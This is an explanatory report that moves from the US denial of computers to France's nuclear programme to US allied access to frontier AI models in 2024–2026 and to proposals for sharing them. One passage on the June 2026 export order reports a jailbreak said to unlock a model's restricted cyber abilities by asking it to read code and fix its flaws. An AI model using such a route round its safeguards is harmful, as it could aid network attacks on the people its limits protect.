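By then France had a working nuclear force. In *Débat*, the transcript of a discussion among veterans of the programme, the French military engineer Paul Bonnet recalled that the first bomb was operational by 1963, though he thought its workings "very questionable". The first squadron of Mirage IV bombers followed in October 1964. France tested a hydrogen bomb of about 2.6 megatons in the Pacific on 24 August 1968.

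### The refused computers

In the 1960s the Americans moved from not helping the French programme to actively obstructing it, and computers were where this hurt most.

Weapon designers can't watch closely what happens inside a bomb, so they need computers to model how the explosive squeezes the nuclear material and how heat and radiation spread through it. They then compare the results with a few expensive tests. A faster computer lets them try more designs before they fire one. The CDC 6600, released by the American company Control Data in 1964, was the fastest computer in the world, and the CEA wanted one.

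In 1958 and 1959 the Americans had already refused France an inertial guidance system, which steers a missile without outside signals. Pierre Mounier-Kuhn, a historian of French computing, lists the refusals in slides for Inria's *Séminaire supercalculateurs* (2013). He also reports there that on 1 August 1963 Kennedy made all American help conditional on French nuclear policy complying with the McMahon Act and on French integration in NATO.

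President Johnson's administration put the policy in writing on 20 April 1964. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), or NSAM 294, stated that the United States opposed new national nuclear forces. It exempted forces that were assigned to NATO and would be used only for the alliance unless "supreme national interests were at stake". This exemption followed the Nassau formula, so Britain's new Polaris force qualified and the French force did not.

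The directive required agencies to block anything likely to affect the "timing, quality or costs" of French warheads or strategic missiles. It covered sales of equipment, joint research, exchanges between companies and deals through third parties. It also ruled out anything that would mark the United States as a major supplier, even if the technical effect was small. Officials were not to "restrict unduly" cooperation on other subjects.

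Two computer sales to France were pending that November. Rusk had been clear about the uranium, but he was undecided about these. No agreement between governments was at stake, so he thought the main question was whether a refusal would slow the French enough to justify interfering with trade. In May 1965 (some accounts say a year later), the US government refused the export licence for the CEA's computer.

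The ban applied to France's weapons programme, not to the whole country. By Mounier-Kuhn's count, France had 148 large computers in 1969, second only to the United States, and seven of them belonged to the CDC 6000 family. The American Treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, and the French finance minister, Michel Debré, exchanged letters setting out that advanced American computers could go to France, but not for the design of nuclear weapons.

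Fowler justified this partly by the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which France had not signed and which forbids its members to encourage anyone's tests in the atmosphere. But the real basis was NSAM 294, and in 1975 Lodal and Sonnenfeldt told Kissinger, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, that they saw "little basis" for reading the treaty as Fowler had.

### How much delay?

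France took eight and a half years to get from its first fission test to its first hydrogen bomb. The United States took seven, Britain five and China less than three. Computers are unlikely to explain France's delay. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, fourteen months before France, with much slower machines than the CDC 6600. American, Soviet and British designers had all succeeded in the 1950s, before any computer that fast existed.

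France's hydrogen bomb programme seems to have been short of ideas more than computing power. Pierre Billaud, a physicist who worked on the bomb, later described a programme that lacked direction and spent years on unpromising designs. By his account, his colleague Michel Carayol found the right principle in April 1967, and Sir William Cook, who had been scientific director of Britain's 1957 hydrogen bomb tests, confirmed it that autumn through a French attaché in London. This is one participant's memory of secret events, but if it is right, France's most useful foreign help came from a conversation with a British scientist. Cook may not have revealed any American secret, because Britain had exploded its own hydrogen bomb before its exchange with America began.

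Enriched uranium was another constraint, and a better computer could not have made up for a shortage of it. The CIA expected the French plant at Pierrelatte, in the Rhône valley, to produce small amounts of weapon-grade uranium by 1965, and the plant did not reach full production until 1967.

The refusal probably delayed the first French hydrogen bomb by months at most. It may have slowed later work more, when designers wanted lighter warheads for submarine missiles and needed many more calculations. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* gave a similar opinion in 1976 about a later machine, the CDC 7600. It said that refusing the sale would not stop the French, "though it may slow that process somewhat", since they could combine several less advanced American computers that they already owned. Kissinger was arguing for the sale, and the French programme was more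 advanced by then, so his judgement doesn't necessarily apply to the 1960s.

### Plan Calcul

De Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry, in July 1966. It did so partly because the American company General Electric had taken control of Bull, France's largest computer maker, in 1964. Officials were already writing reports on how to rescue the industry when the CDC 6600 was refused. The refusal, which is usually said to have provoked the plan, angered French officials and gave the plan's supporters a strong argument.

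The government merged smaller French firms into a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), and appointed Robert Galley, who had come from the CEA, to direct the effort. It also founded a research institute, now called Inria.

The plan did not give the bomb designers what they had been refused. CII was to make medium-sized machines for business and administration, and Mounier-Kuhn describes the plans for a large computer, the P4, as "very vague". Focusing on medium-sized machines made commercial sense because the market for giant scientific computers was tiny, but the weapons programme still relied on American machines. According to *Plan Calcul* (2022), an article on the programme's archives, the government had hoped to create a normal industry but became its funder, entrepreneur and customer. In the mid-1970s a new government gave up on an independent CII and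 merged it with Honeywell-Bull, which had a large American shareholder.

Denying France computers therefore had a modest effect on its weapons and a larger one on its industrial policy. American officials had targeted the CEA, but French politicians concluded that any sector that depended on American computers was vulnerable.

### What did exclusion change?

Exclusion did not cause France to build the bomb. French governments made the decisions before July 1958, without knowing whether Congress would amend the law, and de Gaulle told Dulles that France would have atomic bombs whatever happened. Exclusion also did not create de Gaulle's wish for a larger French role in the world, which he had pursued since 1940.

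It also seems a weak explanation for the break with NATO. De Gaulle's complaint was about American command and the lack of consultation, and an arrangement like Britain's would have settled neither. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records what Pierre de Leusse, the French representative at NATO, told his American counterpart before a meeting between the two presidents. He said the key was a share in decisions on using nuclear weapons, not the secrets of making them. De Leusse had reason to play down France's interest in those secrets, since it had already been refused them, but de Gaulle's September memorandum supports his account.

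France had two possible reasons for withdrawing its Mediterranean fleet from NATO command. De Gaulle had warned in September 1958 that French cooperation in NATO would depend on the response to his proposals, and France withdrew the fleet three months after Dulles refused them. France was also fighting a war in Algeria and wanted its ships free to protect the route there.

Exclusion made the French programme slower and more expensive. Britain's barter with America meant it didn't need a new uranium enrichment plant, while France had to build one at Pierrelatte. France's first nuclear submarine, Le Redoutable, entered service in 1971, eight years after Britain's Dreadnought, which had an American reactor. France carried out 210 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1996, compared with Britain's 45. Some of that gap reflects French choices, since France also built its own missiles and more kinds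 of warhead, but Britain could skip many tests because it had American results.

In return, France kept the independence that Britain had traded away. It could share its technology without foreign permission, and no American budget decision could leave it without a missile. De Gaulle valued this independence highly and might have refused a French version of the 1958 agreement because of its conditions, but the United States never offered one. American officials could have done so after 1964, when France had bombs in service, laboratories and a testing site, and could reasonably claim to have met the statute's test. By then, however, their policy under NSAM 294 was to keep France out.

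### Secret help

Richard Nixon admired de Gaulle and thought that a stronger French force would complicate matters for the Soviet Union. After he met de Gaulle's successor, Georges Pompidou, in February 1970, he approved help with French missiles and advice on nuclear safety. This assistance stayed secret until 1989, when Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, published "The Covert French Connection" in Foreign Policy. Ullman had interviewed more than a hundred former officials.

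The documents Burr collected confirm most of the story, with some corrections. Ullman's sources dated the help to 1973, but it began modestly in June 1970, when John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, went to Paris. He discussed more reliable engines and tougher materials for re-entry vehicles, the casings that protect warheads as they come back through the atmosphere. He refused to provide a navigation system that steered by the stars, because it would have made French missiles accurate enough to attack Soviet weapons. Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, flew home on the same plane as Foster and advised Kissinger, "please don't". The French later said the help saved them time and money.

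In 1973 Galley, by then defence minister, asked for help closer to weapon design. The law prohibited giving France designs, so he proposed "negative guidance", in which French scientists would describe what they were doing or planning and the Americans would tell them whether they were heading in the right direction. Learning that an approach is wrong can save a designer years of work.

Kissinger was openly manipulative about it. He wanted to give the French "tid-bits" to "whet their appetites", and hoped that nuclear rivalry with Britain would help "keep Europe from developing their unity as a bloc against us". He also controlled the details himself. In 1975 the Pentagon wanted to expose French re-entry vehicle materials in a Nevada nuclear test without telling the French. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt recommended agreeing, though they thought an "overenthusiastic" Pentagon employee might leak the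 result to Paris. Kissinger approved, and wrote "See me" in the margin.

It is still unclear when negative guidance on warheads began. According to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975), American officials told a French visitor in November 1975 that they had no authority to help design a booster trigger, because doing so conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act. Ullman thought cooperation was probably most intense a few years later, under President Carter. Some of his sources admitted that nobody could really know what American scientists told French colleagues over lunch once they had permission to talk.

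Secrecy made selling computers to France awkward. In 1974 Kissinger told the French he would view a request for the CDC 7600 favourably, so they ordered one. Licensing officials knew only of NSAM 294 and balked. IBM, which had obeyed the rules and turned down similar business, found out and complained. In 1976 Kissinger recommended the sale as an exception, to follow satisfactory talks with the visiting French president.

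This help differed from the British exchange in size, and also because it depended on a president's favour rather than a treaty that Congress had examined. White House staff could speed it up or slow it down from month to month, but could not defend it in public. It became more regular only in the 1990s, after the Cold War, when The Independent reported that France and the United States had secretly signed a pact to share information on nuclear weapons technology.

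### Britain and France

Britain and France, which Washington had treated so differently, began to cooperate more closely in the 1990s. In 1995 John Major and Jacques Chirac declared that they could not imagine a threat to one country's vital interests that did not also threaten the other's.

David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy signed a treaty at Lancaster House in London on 2 November 2010 to share facilities for testing the behaviour of warheads without nuclear explosions. The two countries built a centre at Valduc, in Burgundy, where powerful X-ray machines photograph materials as explosives compress them, and a smaller one at Aldermaston to develop the technology. Sharing the machines saves each country a great deal of money. Each can run its experiments privately, so Britain can use the Valduc centre without showing France a warhead that contains American secrets.

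Keir Starmer and Emmanuel Macron went further in the Northwood declaration of 10 July 2025. They said that their countries' nuclear forces remain independent but "can be co-ordinated", and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both countries. A steering group led by the Élysée and the Cabinet Office oversees work on policy, capabilities and operations. The group gives France regular talks with another nuclear power about how the two might act together, which is part of what de Gaulle had asked for in 1958. Each leader still decides alone whether to use nuclear weapons.

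## What access to frontier AI has the United States given its allies so far?

There is no equivalent of the Mutual Defence Agreement for AI, and no treaty obliges the United States to let an ally use, test or hold a frontier model. Britain has come closest to privileged access through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before release. But developers give AISI access under voluntary agreements, and in 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to American models, once by legal order and otherwise by asking the companies.

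### The 2024 memorandum

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023. In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, agreed a memorandum of understanding between AISI and its new American counterpart. The two institutes would develop tests for advanced models together, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. They also planned at least one joint test of a publicly available model and would consider exchanging staff.

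A memorandum of understanding states what governments intend to do and can't be enforced in court. This one covered testing methods and staff, so the companies still decided whether either institute could test a model before release. Later in 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI let the two institutes jointly test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release.

### The chip rule and its tiers

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for the export of advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies and partners in the top tier, including Britain and France, would be able to import chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would get almost none. Most countries, including some NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, were in the middle tier and would face a cap on how many chips each could buy.

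The rule was the closest the United States has come to formal tiered access for AI, in which a leading state gives some allies deeper access to a technology than others. It would also have added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the official list of controlled exports.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect, saying it had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. Countries in the middle tier welcomed the end of their caps. But the Commerce Department also lost the category that would have covered model weights and an existing ranking of who could receive them, so officials had to improvise when they wanted to restrict a particular model a year later.

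### The technology deal and AUKUS

In September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed another memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, covering AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear power. It included further cooperation between the two testing institutes. That December the United States suspended work on the deal because of trade disagreements largely unrelated to AI, including British food standards and Britain's tax on digital services. The deal played no visible part in the 2026 disputes over access to models.

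AUKUS has produced more practical cooperation, but on specialised military models far smaller than a frontier model. At a trial in southern England in 2023, British, American and Australian forces flew drones together, exchanged the AI models that identified targets, and retrained some of them in flight. The three countries have also worked on shared software to analyse signals from sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines. Their defence ministries can exchange these models without involving Anthropic or OpenAI. The AUKUS treaty on submarine reactors does not oblige anyone to share AI.

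### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but did not release it to the public, because it feared people could use the model to find and exploit security flaws in computer networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. At this point Anthropic chose its own partners.

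In June the company launched two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both used the same underlying model, but only selected organisations could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 was open to the public and had extra safeguards, which AISI helped test before the launch.

At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was shutting off both models for everyone because this was the only way to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

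The order therefore explains why even Americans lost access to Fable 5, although the government had not banned them from using it. Anthropic had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people and could hardly have checked their citizenship in an evening.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon had found one that it believed gave Fable the abilities of Mythos, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and it said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer could make a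 model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, but the government never published its evidence. Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and reflected an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global reports that when questioners pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to AISI's American counterpart, which is part of the same department.

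### Was using Fable an export?

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawfare explained that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. According to Just Security, the department had regularly sent these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

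Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Before the letter became public, Lawfare wrote that the government had at least a plausible legal framework. Harvard Law Review, writing after Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, was more doubtful. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order, however, covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as organisations not incorporated in the United States, which on its face included the British government.

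It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user types a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the model's weights or source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover.

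The government could argue that access still gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself had often warned that Chinese laboratories were doing this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. An engineer can, with effort, work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is strong for users inside the country, but it doesn't settle how the law treats someone sending a prompt from London.

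A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. The department lifted the order a week later, so the court may never rule on these issues.

### How the order affected Britain

The order made no exception for allies, so a British hospital faced the same ban as a Chinese arms manufacturer. In this respect the order was cruder than the abandoned chip rule and closer to the McMahon Act. Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. The State Department, which is responsible for America's alliances, therefore had no formal say in an order that cut off every allied user.

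Members of the House of Lords asked about the order on 16 June. The minister replied that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release, and had used that access to identify risks, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister also listed £1.6 billion of public investment in British AI, with £500 million for companies and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. The reply was accurate but did not deal with the problem, because early testing had shown Britain what the models could do without keeping them available to British users.

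In late June the Commerce Department first restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that he was lifting the ban because the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks".

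### From orders to requests

While the order was still in force, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied but publicly complained that the process kept the best tools from many people, including "global partners who need them", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

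The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were at least partly worried about hacking when they issued the June order to Anthropic. Some people might suspect that the order was a punishment, because the administration had quarrelled with Anthropic earlier in the year over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". But officials had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI and restricted its model too. They did treat the companies differently, since OpenAI got a request before its launch and Anthropic got an order three days after its own.

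In July the government took a larger role in choosing who could use these models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had each chosen the outside partners for their most capable cybersecurity models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the partner lists would now need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said that companies took part voluntarily. That was true in law, but the companies had just seen what the Commerce Department could do to a model in one evening, which must have made it harder to refuse.

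Trump had also signed an executive order in June that invited developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before a wider release. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft proposed 90 days. In August officials met the companies to finalise a security review that would cover only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the main developers affected. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people in allied countries can download and keep them, so Washington has much less control over them.

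### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its testing before release. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

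AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He also pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models in the world, before its release that month. So Britain had lost early access to one company's newest model but not to frontier models in general, and ministers never confirmed any wider loss.

It is unclear whether Anthropic or the government decided to exclude AISI. British officials privately worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, which would make the exclusion a business decision. But Anthropic had let AISI test its earlier models, had no obvious commercial reason to stop, and was coordinating access with the government. The exclusion is also puzzling because, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI could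 test Mythos 5 even though that model had also been restricted to selected American organisations for a time.

### The September request

A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official explained the request by saying that the developers are American and that the government had treated every new frontier model this way (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

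The stated aim was to secure American computer systems before partners got the models. This makes some sense, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and the United States would rather fix its own systems before other governments learn about the flaws. But the policy also meant that Britain would test American models only after American officials had finished with them, and nobody announced a deadline for finishing.

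The official's claim that this had been the policy for every new model is hard to check. It fits AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra if American officials had already reviewed that model, which is unconfirmed. It also fits Mythos 5.1 if their review was still under way. In that case, Anthropic was following the request before the public knew about it. Mint relays Politico's view that the company appeared to be complying. There was apparently no legal order this time; the White House had only asked two companies to delay something they were doing voluntarily.

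British officials played down the effect and said the two countries were working closely together. The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the prime minister. He had spent that week at the United Nations in New York, presenting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and proposing a leading role for AISI, Business Standard reported. He wanted a single set of global principles for AI, but Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

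### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. American developers could again give AISI early access to their models without getting into trouble with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

In a speech in London the next day, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the others and left it unclear whether AISI could now test Mythos 5.1. Gemini was a slightly odd example, since the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

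According to the Indian Express, when reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models, based on conversations the government had had. He had just announced a diplomatic success and had good reason to make it sound secure, but he offered no firmer assurance. Neither government published a text that would commit the United States to anything.

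Accounts differ on why Washington changed course. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. NDTV Profit reported that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles for getting ministers and technology executives talking. The King had invited executives to Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September and urged them to keep AI under control. The expected guests included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, according to Newsit's *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος για Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). The meeting may have helped, but it took place a week before the request became public, and most of the people there ran companies, while the White House had imposed the restriction. American policy was also changing for other reasons. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which was a firmer position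 than Trump had taken before.

### What Britain brings

In exchange, Britain can offer the United States skill in testing frontier models, but not a frontier model of its own, because it has no developer to match OpenAI or Anthropic.

On 1 December AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Both had solved Zero Energy, the hardest cyberattack test AISI had designed, which simulates the computer network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours with no human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

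The simulated network had no human defenders, so a real company with alert security staff would be a harder target. AISI also ran the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. It nonetheless called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because both models had carried out original security research on their own, which AISI had not seen before. It had no evidence that progress in this area would slow down.

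These results show why American companies and officials might want AISI's help. Few organisations can build a realistic network for an AI to attack, and fewer have seen so many companies' models at the same stage. The results also show how quickly these tests go out of date. A test that two models have already solved can't show how much better the next model is. AISI therefore has to keep building harder tests, and it needs early access to new models to know how hard to make them.

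AISI also has roughly eight times the budget of its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which gets about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press (2026). The American body had also stopped publishing its reports because officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told it to. Cairncross's office later made the September request.

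The comparison covers only these two bodies, not the American intelligence agencies and national laboratories that can also test models in secret. Their spending on this testing is not public. AISI's budget gives Britain some influence because it pays for published findings that companies, foreign governments and the American public can use. But the United States could produce many of these findings itself by spending more on its own institute, and Britain is unlikely to spend what it would take to replace the American models.

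### Military AI and Canada

On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Burnham announced a defence partnership with the United States on AI and autonomous systems. It links Britain's Defence Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office at the US Department of War. The two bodies are to speed up work on military AI that both countries' forces can use together, and to protect critical infrastructure, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. The announcement did not promise Britain access to any frontier model, and both governments evidently considered the partnership compatible with making British testers wait for American models.

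Closer military cooperation could make Britain more dependent on the United States. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) describes worries in Westminster about a "kill switch", where Washington might cut off a model that British forces were using. It argues that accidental failures are also a risk, and that Britain would suffer if its testers could not learn what was wrong with a model before the armed forces relied on it. It says British access currently depends on trust and goodwill, both of which are scarce. Britain has also looked for other partners. In August it became the first foreign country to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military systems on battlefield data.

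In October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security first agreed in May 2024. They will work on common security standards and regularly share knowledge of frontier models, new risks and testing methods. They will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating their tests, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer. Sensitive reports can go through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

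The agreement could help Canadian officials learn more about what American models can do, but it cannot give them the models, because Britain has none to pass on. If the US government again asked the companies to stop sharing, both countries would soon be working from old results.

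## What have people proposed for sharing frontier AI among allies?

The most detailed plans for sharing frontier AI among allies come from researchers and former officials, not governments. Many of these plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do, and the superintelligence that might follow it.

Four of the plans put the United States at the centre. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of building AGI, supported by a coalition of democracies. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look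 like* (2026) describes a jointly owned organisation like Intelsat, a consortium that ran communications satellites. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), by Philip Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, proposes a small coalition to study how enemies might use AI and to prepare defences.

Two other proposals are for countries that doubt the United States would offer them a worthwhile place. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized countries build frontier models together without the United States. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a 2026 commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, urges Britain and Canada to concentrate on using AI well.

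| Plan | Members | What they share | Who decides | What outsiders get | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Project | US and a coalition of democracies | Scientists and chips | US government | Benefits, under a non-proliferation regime | AI companies join a national effort |
| Allied partnership | US, allied democracies, companies | Costs, chips, use of the model | US government, after consultation | Advanced chips, if their AI rules pass inspection | A pilot model |
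| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others can buy in | Ownership, profits, data centres, weights | Votes by ownership, 52% American | Cheap access and some profit, if they stop frontier training | Allies form a bloc and bargain with the US |
| Coalition defence | US and UK testing institutes, then selected allies | Threat testing and defences | Each government for itself | Safety guidance and a chip suppliers' group | Expand the 2024 testing memorandum |
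| Bridge-power blueprint | Mid-sized AI countries | Chips, researchers, data | Managers whom members appoint | Research partnerships | Pool existing and planned data centres |
| UK–Canada deployment | Britain and Canada | Procurement, testing, staff | The two governments | A chance for allies to join later | A bilateral agreement |

### The missing precedent

No published plan for allied AI seems to use the 1958 agreement as its model, although several of these authors know the nuclear history well.

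Aschenbrenner compares his project to the Manhattan Project throughout his essay. According to *AGI as National Security*, a reader's notes on the essay, he based the inner coalition on the Quebec Agreement and the wider regime on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. The Quebec Agreement lasted less than five years, so it is a discouraging model for allies who want a promise they can rely on. But unlike the 1958 agreement, it gave Britain a say in how the United States used the bomb.

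Belfield mentions Britain's Polaris and Trident missiles in passing, but prefers the F-35 fighter programme as a model. Its partner countries belong to one of three tiers, depending partly on how much they pay. The tier affects how much technology a country receives, whether its companies can bid for work and how early it gets access. Belfield concedes that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending.

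Zelikow and colleagues come closest to discussing the 1958 agreement. They write that Britain and America collaborated closely on the bomb and that the relationship was "torn before it was eventually patched up", but they do not name the agreement that repaired it. They also warn against atomic analogies that formally divide countries into "haves" and "have nots", since the leading AI countries have not yet worked out their own rules. That is a fair objection to copying the 1958 law, because the substantial progress test wrote such a division into statute.

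### Who would decide?

Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners. He thinks the alternatives he considers, such as unanimity, one vote per country or votes in proportion to money contributed, all risk deadlock or the US being outvoted, so Washington would be unlikely to accept them. Allies could protect their interests by complaining, or by leaving and taking their money and resources with them.

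This protection weakens as the project goes on. An ally that has already helped pay for a data centre in the United States and sent its best researchers there has less left to withhold. Britain was in a similar position in 1962, when the Americans cancelled Skybolt after they had got their submarine base.

Forethought proposes giving the allies formal votes. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. The United States would own 52% of the organisation and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing around the world, leaving 23% for later investors. Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join.

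A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could win any of those votes alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or changing the principles it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

The condition about founders could decide whether the allies had any real power, because companies could own shares but not vote. If companies bought all of the 23% and only voting shares counted, America's 52% would be just over two-thirds of the votes, and the founders' rule would be the only check on the United States. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves this rule out. That may well be an oversight, since Forethought presents the note as unfinished work and expects many details to be wrong.

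Zelikow and colleagues largely avoid the problem because they do not propose that allies build a frontier model together. Each government would continue to regulate its own companies. The joint body would assess threats, protect the companies' secrets and stay separate from the regulators.

### What would the allies receive?

Belfield describes two ways for the partnership to share a finished model. It could keep the weights and give people in member countries hosted access. Or it could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which could adapt the model and offer it to local users. He compares the second arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Inspectors would have to check that licence holders did not copy the weights or retrain the model to do something dangerous.

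Hosted access is safer for the supplier, while a local copy is more useful to the ally and may respond faster. The partnership could choose either, and Belfield doesn't say that an ally would be entitled to the weights. The main training cluster would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect it.

Forethought would spread the physical assets much more widely. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for them. The organisation would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The aim is to stop the United States from seizing everything once the project has produced AGI.

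The encryption would protect the weights best while nobody was using them. A model normally has to run on unencrypted weights, so once the founders had unlocked them, whoever controlled the building might be able to copy them. Forethought proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible".

Zelikow and colleagues propose sharing knowledge of dangers instead. Governments would gain some of this knowledge by deliberately training models to do harm, to learn what an enemy could do and how to recognise the signs. Zelikow and colleagues call this a "morally challenging necessity". They would admit few countries to such work, and do not think Five Eyes membership should automatically qualify a country.

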